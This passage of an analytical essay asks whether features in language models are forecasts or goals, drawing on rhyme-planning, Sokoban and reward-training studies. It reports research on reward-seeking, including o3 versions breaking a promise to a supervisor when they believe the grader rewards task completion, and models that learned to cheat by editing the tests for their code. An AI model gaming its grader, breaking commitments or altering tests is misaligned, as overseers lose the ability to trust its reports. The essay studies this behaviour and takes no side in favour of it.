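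*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) reports that in Gemma 2, pre-cached features contributed less to predicting tokens further ahead than did features that served the immediate prediction. How far ahead a model prepares also depends on the task. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) found that small models trained on an artificial grammar mostly prepared for the next few tokens, while models trained to find paths stored information about tokens much further on.

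Even deliberate preparation needn't involve a target, since in pretraining it can help the model only by improving its predictions of later words. A neighbour who predicts what someone will buy on Saturday might check on Friday which shops will be open. She does this to improve her prediction, without trying to get anything bought.

### Forecasting the end of the line

This leads to a serious objection to reading the planned rhyme as a target. Many poets choose a rhyme first and then write a line that leads to it, so the early words of a line depend on the last one. A model that predicts their poems well has to forecast the last word and use that forecast to predict the others:

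P(next word) = sum over possible last words of P(last word) × P(next word given that last word)

All the probabilities here also depend on the text so far. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60% of lines following the one about the carrot end in "rabbit" and 40% in "habit". After "His hunger was", the next word is "like" in 50% of the "rabbit" lines and 5% of the "habit" lines. A good forecaster would give "like" a probability of 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.32. If we remove "rabbit" from the model's forecast, the probability of "like" falls to 0.05, and the model will probably write something else. If we insert "green", it will predict words that tend to come before "green". Lindsey and colleagues saw both changes.

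The objection shows that planned words need not be targets just because they shape earlier words, but not that they are only forecasts. If a forecast of "rabbit" makes the model write "like a starving" during generation, the forecast helps bring "rabbit" about. Ward's condition doesn't exclude a state for also being a forecast, so on a literal reading this forecast may already meet it.

Ward sets this condition because she wants a representation of grasping to explain why the monkey succeeds even when the object is slippery or something blocks its arm. The rhyme experiments don't test this, because they changed which word the model was heading towards but didn't then make that word harder to reach. To find out whether the model keeps working towards "rabbit", we need to add an obstacle and see how the model responds.

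### Forcing an unexpected word

A researcher could do this by inserting a word that the model didn't choose. Suppose she lets the model write "His hunger was", adds "a powerful" herself, and then lets it continue. Suppose also that these two words appear at this point in 1% of the lines that end in "rabbit" and 20% of those that end in "habit". A forecaster would treat them as evidence about the rest of the line:

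P("rabbit" after "a powerful") = (0.6 × 0.01) / (0.6 × 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.2) ≈ 0.07

It would therefore end about 7 lines in a hundred with "rabbit". A model that was working towards "rabbit" would end many more lines with the word, because it would steer the line back to it, perhaps by writing that his hunger was "a powerful urge to become a rabbit". The model doesn't recompute its activity at earlier positions, so the features at the line break stay the same. The result therefore depends on how later computation uses them.

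The model has to return to the particular word, not just to the rhyme, because the first line is still there and any good forecaster of couplets expects a rhyme. The inserted words also have to look like the poet's own. If a note explained that a friend had added them as a joke, a forecaster might expect the poet to recover and finish the line as she had planned. If the model does return to "rabbit", the experimenter should suppress the "rabbit" features at the line break and check that the model no longer returns to the word.

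The hardest part is knowing what an accurate forecast would be, since real couplets about carrots and hunger are rare. An experimenter could train a small model on artificial verses from a program that picks the last word first, then chooses the rest to fit it. The experimenter would then know the true frequencies and could check whether the model returned to the planned word more often than those frequencies justified.

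Two published experiments come close to this test. In one, Hanna and Ameisen had models write the second line of a couplet while steered towards a different rhyme, then removed the last word, switched off the steering and had the models complete the line. The models returned to the original rhyme nearly 60% of the time. They did so nearly 100% of the time after their own unsteered lines, but that figure is inflated because the researchers had selected couplets in which the model rhymed successfully. The steered line is a real disturbance, and the models often recovered from it, but they could have done so by using the first line, as a forecaster would. They also had to supply only one word, so they had no chance to reach the rhyme by a longer route.

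The other is G. and Lindsey's "Haggis is" experiment, which measured only the model's uncertainty. The experiment would be much closer to the test if the model continued its answer for a few sentences.

### Plans in a box-pushing game

Interventions on plans have gone further in Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. The player can't pull a box, so one bad push can make a level impossible to finish. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studied a network that had learned the game from rewards, on an eight-by-eight grid with four boxes. Its designers didn't give it a model of the game or a planning method.

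Bush and colleagues trained probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the player would next step onto it and the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. Drawn as arrows on the board, these predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to marked squares. The network built these routes in stages, working forwards from the boxes and backwards from the marked squares. In some examples, it began with a short route that wouldn't work and replaced it with a longer one. When the researchers made it wait for five moves before playing, its plans became more accurate.

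They then designed levels with a short route, which the network normally took, and a long one. They altered the network's activity so that it represented "never" on squares along the short route, and they added an arrow pointing to the start of the long one. For comparison, they made changes of the same size using probes with random weights. The table shows how often the network completed the level by the long route.

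| Layer of the network | Player's route, trained probes | Player's route, random probes | Box's route, trained probes | Box's route, random probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random changes sometimes worked too, so part of the effect on the player's route may come from disrupting the usual plan. But the trained probes worked much better. The researchers also supplied only the beginning of the long route, and the network worked out the rest and finished the level.

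*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes how a similar network does this. The network stores future moves in particular parts of its activity and extends them into paths, step by step, from the boxes and the marked squares. Where a path meets an obstacle, a negative value spreads back along it and erases the last few steps, which lets another path take over. The box's destination can stay the same while the route changes, so this comes close to meeting Ward's condition.

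An arrow on the board can also be a target on a smaller scale. To push a box to the right, the player has to get to its left side, and may start from any part of the board. The arrow for that push could then lead to different moves depending on where the player starts. Ward allows for this, since she holds that the same thing can be a behaviour in one explanation and an outcome in another.

The forecasting objection is weaker here than it is for couplets. The arrows do predict the network's moves, and Bush and colleagues trained their probes to read them that way. But the network didn't learn by copying other players, so it isn't forecasting someone else's plan, as a language model might forecast a poet's. Changing the prediction also changes the moves the network makes.

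### A target in a computation and a goal of the model

Suppose a language model passed the forced-word test and kept returning to "rabbit" however the experimenter interrupted it. The word would then be a target in the computation that produces the line, but we might still hesitate to say that the model wanted to write about rabbits.

An interpreter translating an angry speech into German may have to hold the verb "destroy" in mind until the end of a sentence and choose the earlier words to fit it. If a cough interrupts her, she finds another way to reach the verb. She is working towards that word because her goal is to translate the speech. She doesn't want to destroy anything, and she will have forgotten the verb by the next paragraph.

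The planned rhyme is at least as local. It comes from the first line of the couplet, and a different first line would produce a different rhyme. If the same model scores a finished couplet, the same features become active at the line break but don't change any words. In the grid-world study, the destination likewise came from the prompt, and a new prompt would have replaced it.

A goal of the model would need a wider role than this. We would expect it to last from one text to another, or at least to return without a prompt supplying it. We would also expect it to combine with what the model knows, as the runner's goal does when she learns about stretching. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* proposes a related standard of using interventions to find mechanisms that store information about a goal and keep it stable. A representation of a rhyme that disappears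 at the end of the line wouldn't meet this standard.

Planning a word differs from having a lasting goal partly in degree, because large goals depend on small targets. Someone who wants to run a marathon also has to aim for the next turn, and a model with a lasting goal would probably have to plan its sentences too. A model that plans a word therefore has some of the machinery it would need to pursue a goal. But a model that only predicted what careful writers would write would need much of the same machinery.

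## Whether reward training changes the verdict

The argument about token promotion was about base models, which hardly anyone uses today. In *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*, Lambert (2026) describes how developers pretrain a model on web text, then train it on better text that includes worked-out reasoning, and finally use reward training across roughly a million task environments. On balance, reward training now takes more computing power than pretraining. The developers of Beam, a recent model, pretrained it on 6,144 chips for under four weeks. They then spent four weeks on reward training with about 10,500 chips, during which the model made more than 100 million attempts at tasks. Lambert finds it unclear whether a true base model, with almost no trained ability to reason step by step, still exists.

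According to Premise 3, whether promoting a token is good or bad depends only on how likely the token was. That may now be true of the smaller part of a model's training, measured by computing power.

### Rewarding a model for its own words

In pretraining, each example moves the logit of token i in proportion to yᵢ − pᵢ, where y marks the word that came next in the corpus. The simplest kind of reward training uses almost the same formula:

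change in logit i ∝ (reward − average reward) × (yᵢ − pᵢ)

But y now marks the word the model produced. If the grader scores the result above average, training pushes the model toward that word as though it had been the right answer, and if the score is below average, training pushes the model away from it.

Suppose a grader gives a reward of 1 to every holiday letter that says "Rome" and 0 to the others. Training on this reward raises Rome's logit, on average, in proportion to p(1 − p), where p is the model's probability of writing "Rome". This quantity is positive however rarely people write about Rome, so training keeps raising the probability until the model always writes "Rome", whereas pretraining stopped raising it once it matched the corpus.

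Developers often subtract a penalty from the reward as the model moves away from the base model. The penalty is a number β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new probabilities and the old ones. The table uses β = 0.5 and assumes that the city is the only word left to write.

| Amount added to Rome's logit | Average reward (the probability of Rome) | Average reward minus penalty |
|---|---|---|
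| 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.47 |
| 4 | 0.95 | 0.38 |
| 6 | 0.99 | 0.32 |

With the reward alone, a larger addition is always better, whereas adding 6 was worse than adding nothing when measured against the corpus. The penalty brings the best addition back down to 2, but this value is now a compromise between the grader's preferences and the base model's output probabilities, and no longer depends on how many real letters mention Rome.

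So premise 3 fails for reward training. This training also provides the history that Millikan's theory requires and that pretraining lacked, because the word's appearance in the model's own text can now help explain why the feature is there.

That still leaves open whether the feature is a trigger or a target. Langosco and colleagues trained their CoinRun agents only by reward, and the agents learned to run to the right. Reward can strengthen a trigger as easily as it can build a target, if the trigger leads to reward during training.

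### Butlin on reinforcement and agency

Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, argues that this difference in training separates agents from systems that aren't agents. He starts from the philosopher Fred Dretske's theory, which counts a bird's eating red pellets as an action if the bird learned to eat them because one of its visual states correlates with red pellets. Butlin objects that AlexNet, a program that learned to classify images from labelled examples, also meets this condition, even though it doesn't seem to be pursuing anything. It learned to answer "panda" because some of its internal patterns correlate with pandas.

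What AlexNet lacks, according to Butlin, is any sensitivity to instrumental value, meaning the value an output has because of what it makes possible later. Its training supplied the right answer for each image, and its answers had no effect on which image came next. A reinforcement learner gets only a score, and what it does changes the situation it faces next. Butlin's main example is a system that learned to play Atari games. It keeps an estimate, Q(s, a), of the total reward to expect after taking action a in situation s, and after each step it adjusts that estimate in the direction of

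R + γ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

R is the immediate reward, s′ is the new situation, a′ is the best action there, and γ discounts later rewards. Suppose that opening a door gives no immediate reward but leads to a room where the system has learned to estimate a reward of 10 points. If γ is 0.9 and the estimate for opening the door is still 0, the formula gives 0 + 9 − 0 = 9. The estimate for opening the door therefore rises, and the system comes to open it because of the reward estimated to follow.

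Base models aren't agents on this account, because their outputs never affected their inputs during training. Using them to write long texts doesn't change how they were trained. Butlin says that a system that learned by supervised training to copy a reinforcement learner's every move wouldn't be an agent either, since the instrumental value of the moves explains only where the training data came from.

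Butlin says that to choose words for the sake of later ones, a language model needs training in which its outputs affect its later inputs, and some way to evaluate sequences of outputs. Reward training can provide both. But Butlin also says most systems that only learn which of several levers gives the most reward aren't agents, because pulling a lever doesn't change the situation. A chatbot that graders score on single replies looks like such a system if a whole reply counts as one output, and like the Atari player if each token does. Butlin treats whole sentences as the outputs of a translation program. A model that learns by writing code, running it and dealing with the error messages is an agent whether an output is a token or a whole reply.

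A dispositionalist about goals will find the imitation case hard to accept, since the copy and the original would behave identically. But even someone who accepts Butlin's conclusion should be careful about applying it to a feature, because he attributes goals to whole systems and only functions to their parts. He also says that his account isn't meant to describe having a goal in mind, or to separate goal-directed behaviour from habit. A reward-trained model could therefore be an agent in his sense even if its "Rome" feature were only a habit reinforced by reward. In *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, Butlin (2023) reserves the stronger description "acting for reasons" for systems that use a model of their environment to search ahead.

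### Reading the trained model as a conditional prediction

The forecasting interpretation has a surprisingly good reply to all this. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, start from the quantity in the last column of the table. If π₀ is the base model's probability distribution over whole texts x, and π is the new model's, training tries to maximise

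J(π) = average of r(x) under π − β × KL(π, π₀)

where r(x) is the reward for a text. Now take the base distribution, multiply the probability of each text by exp(r(x)/β), and divide by a constant Z so that everything adds up to one:

π*(x) = π₀(x) exp(r(x)/β) / Z

Substituting this into the formula for J gives

J(π) = β log Z − β × KL(π, π*)

The term β log Z does not depend on π, and the divergence is never negative, so J is highest when π equals π*. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) includes the same proof and notes that no other distribution reaches this maximum. In the holiday example, a reward of 1 with β = 0.5 multiplies the odds of "Rome" by exp(2), which is the same as adding 2 to its logit.

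This has the form of Bayes's theorem, with the base model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. Suppose readers stamp "approved" on 74% of letters about Rome and 10% of letters about Paris or London. A forecaster who starts with the base model's probabilities and learns that a letter has the stamp should raise the probability of "Rome" from 0.24 to 0.71. On this interpretation, the feature that adds 2 is again part of a forecast, now of how approved letters continue.

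Korbak and colleagues think this is the better way to understand such training. Without the penalty, the best possible model would always write the highest-scoring text. Another method, which fits a model to a target distribution and can't be described as maximising a reward, gets comparable results. They conclude that the training works because it fits a distribution. They call their proposal preliminary because it doesn't explain some regularities in how reward grows during training.

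The equality is sound, but it describes the distribution that training aims for, and many mechanisms could produce that distribution. A publisher could get it without retraining anything, by letting the base model write letters, keeping every one about Rome and throwing away 86% of the others. About 71% of the remaining letters would be about Rome, and the features inside the model would be unchanged from pretraining. Korbak and colleagues mention this kind of filtering as another way to approximate the target. A network could also learn to predict what approved letters tend to contain, or it could work out what its readers want and choose its words to please them. The formula is equally true of all these systems, much as some reward function can be found to fit any distribution.

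Actual training may not reach the optimum either, since the network may be unable to represent the target distribution. Hubinger and colleagues add that, in practice, explicit penalties often make little difference compared with stopping training early. Even at the optimum, networks that behave the same way on the training tasks can behave differently on other tasks, so an experiment could use those other tasks to distinguish them.

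### When the grader and the developer disagree

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment of this kind, which tested whether a model does what its developers intend or what it believes its grader will reward. The two usually coincide, so the researchers made them conflict by changing the model's beliefs.

They did this by training the model on invented documents, such as news articles, style guides and transcripts of company meetings. In one set, OpenAI's automatic grader favours a compact way of building lists in Python and OpenAI's leadership prefers ordinary loops. A second copy of the model gets documents with the preferences reversed. Each copy reads about 20 million tokens, split evenly between the two authorities. The researchers then give both copies ordinary programming tasks and compare them:

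gap = rate of compact lists when the grader favours them − rate when the leadership favours them

A positive gap means that the model favors what the grader prefers over what people prefer. The documents describe only what people and graders prefer, so the model can't be copying an example of how a model behaves. Naming both authorities also matters because, in earlier trials with only one, models inferred that users probably liked whatever the grader liked.

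Højmark and colleagues applied this method to four versions of OpenAI's model o3, saved at different points in a single run of reward training that included no safety training. They tested every pairing of the grader, leadership, users and a fictional European law, using three matters of coding style and 14 kinds of task. On average across the tasks, later versions sided more with the grader in every pairing that included it. The gaps between the other three authorities changed comparatively little, so later versions were probably not just better at absorbing documents.

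Coding style is harmless, so the researchers also tested honesty. In one task, the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain editing tool, then finds that it can't finish the work without that tool. This table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Documents say the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents say the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
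| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

In each condition, the documents attributed the opposite preference to OpenAI's leadership. The late version's honesty therefore depended heavily on what it believed the grader wanted. A task about falsifying reports showed the same pattern. In one transcript, which the researchers picked as a striking example, the model recalls that leadership treats a broken commitment as a failure, reasons that the grader will only run the tests, and breaks its promise.

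The evidence comes from one training run, mostly on short programming tasks. On two of the four main coding evaluations, the increase was smaller and the evidence for it was mixed. The method also needed a lot of adjustment before it worked reliably, and training on the documents may have changed the models in unintended ways. When the researchers tested the method on models they had trained to please one authority, it usually identified the right authority, but a model trained to please users appeared to lean slightly towards the grader on three of four evaluations. A separate check on two models trained by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, was more encouraging. Both models had learned to cheat by editing the tests for their code. The average gap in the grader's favour was 86 percentage points in one, compared with 33 in the original model, and 15 in the other, compared with 2.

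A model that only predicts highly rewarded text would also pass this test. If it believed that graders reward finished tasks, it would expect high-scoring transcripts to contain broken promises. So the experiment doesn't distinguish seeking reward from predicting what gets rewarded. But it is evidence against the idea that the late version only repeats habits that were rewarded in the past. The same kind of belief changed how it built lists, which quotation marks it used and whether it kept its word, and a trigger wouldn't be expected to affect all three. Højmark and colleagues leave open whether such a model would want the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else.

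The blog post *Physics of RL* hypothesizes that reward-seeking is also more likely to emerge when reward training is more varied. Suppose a model makes 10,000 attempts at one task. A trick that works only on that task can be rewarded thousands of times. If the attempts are spread over 1,000 tasks, each such trick has about ten chances to be rewarded, while the strategy of working out what the grader will reward still has 10,000. In the blog post's mathematical toy model, reward-seeking prevails if there is enough variety, even when it is very rare at the start. The hypothesis matters for current models because about a million environments are in use. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, introduces a framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more common, which is meant to help researchers test such arguments.

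### A character or a goal of the model's own

Even if a reward-trained model pursues a goal, that goal may belong to a character the model is portraying rather than to the model itself. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue that pretraining teaches a model to portray many characters, such as the villain in a thriller, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. On this view, it is sensible to attribute goals to the Assistant, as we do to a character in a novel, but it may be a mistake to attribute them to the language model.

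Marks and colleagues point out that features found in a base model usually still represent similar concepts after further training. In one set of models, under 1% of features were specific to the further-trained version. Portraying a helpful character is also a simple way to earn high reward for helpful conversation, so training puts little pressure on the model to develop anything new. But they accept that reward can create goals without any characters, because networks that began with random weights have learned from reward alone to play Go at a superhuman level. They expect more reward training to create more opportunities for this.

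They describe a range of possibilities. At one extreme, the model is like an operating system that runs the Assistant and has no aims of its own. At the other, it is an alien agent that plays the Assistant for its own purposes. One possibility in between is that training builds a simple mechanism for choosing characters. If developers rewarded a model for keeping users talking, it might learn to switch to whichever character a user found most engaging. The system would then work towards engagement even though none of its characters had that goal.

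One of their experiments bears directly on token promotion. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message in which a user promises to flip a coin. If it lands heads, the model will get a question about the odds of rolling a seven with two dice, and if it lands tails, it will have to write a program for poisoning a city's water. The message stops just before the result. Claude continued it with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 variations, Claude consistently favoured the outcome that led to its preferred task, whereas its base model typically gave each side about 50%.

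A fair coin lands heads half the time, so the trained model promotes "heads" far beyond its likelihood. Such a mismatch would count against reading a feature as part of a forecast, and it occurs in the user's words, not the Assistant's. Marks and colleagues conclude that it is too strong to say further training only conditions a predictor, but they don't conclude that the model has goals of its own. The Assistant's preferences may influence everything the model writes, or the model may have learned to predict stories that turn out as the Assistant would like. The experiment compares a base model with a fully trained one, so it can't show whether reward training caused the change.

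### A feature that promotes "Certainly"

A feature might promote "Certainly" at the start of an assistant's reply. If training selects a character, this feature resembles the one that promoted "Kill" in the thriller, because it helps the model predict how an obliging assistant talks, just as the other helped it predict how a villain talks. The Assistant may want to be helpful, but that doesn't make the feature an instruction to say "Certainly".

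If training has given the model a goal of its own, such as a high grade, the feature could be a means to that goal, and its effect should then depend on what the model believes about graders. A researcher could use Højmark and colleagues' method to teach the model that graders dislike "Certainly" while users still love it, and see whether the feature becomes less active or has less influence on the reply. She could also give another copy of the model documents that describe the Assistant as curt but don't mention graders. Marks and colleagues cite an experiment in which a model read many statements that an assistant called Pangolin answers in German, and then answered in German when told to respond as Pangolin. If the feature's effect changed with descriptions of the Assistant but not with beliefs about graders, that would fit the persona view better.

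The feature might also have grown stronger for no reason to do with the word. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses an equation from evolutionary biology to calculate how a trait spreads during training:

change in the average level of the trait = Cov(ω, s)

Here s is the amount of the trait in a given output, and ω is the factor by which training multiplies that output's probability. Suppose that half of a model's answers are careful and half are careless, and that "Certainly" opens 60% of the careful ones and 20% of the careless ones, or 40% overall. Graders reward care and ignore the opening word. If a round of training multiplies the probability of careful answers by 1.5 and that of careless ones by 0.5, "Certainly" will open 50% of answers, even though graders never rewarded the word. The increase of 0.1 equals the covariance between the word's presence and ω.

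This makes it risky to infer a feature's function from the fact that reward training strengthened it. It would help to follow a single output feature through reward training, recording what activates it, what it promotes and how later layers use it. No study seems to have done this in full. The closest may be one cited by Marks and colleagues, which found a direction in chat models' activity that appears to encode their identity as an assistant. The same direction exists in the base models, where it seems to represent human characters who resemble the Assistant. But the direction concerns a whole character rather than a token, and a comparison with base models reflects every stage of later training, not just reward training. Højmark and colleagues also cite Anthropic's findings that Claude Fable 5's internal activity distinguishes tasks that are easy to cheat on from those that aren't. This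 distinction became sharper over training, and steering against the model's representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward. That representation had evidently been helping the model to score well, though it concerned the grader rather than a particular word.
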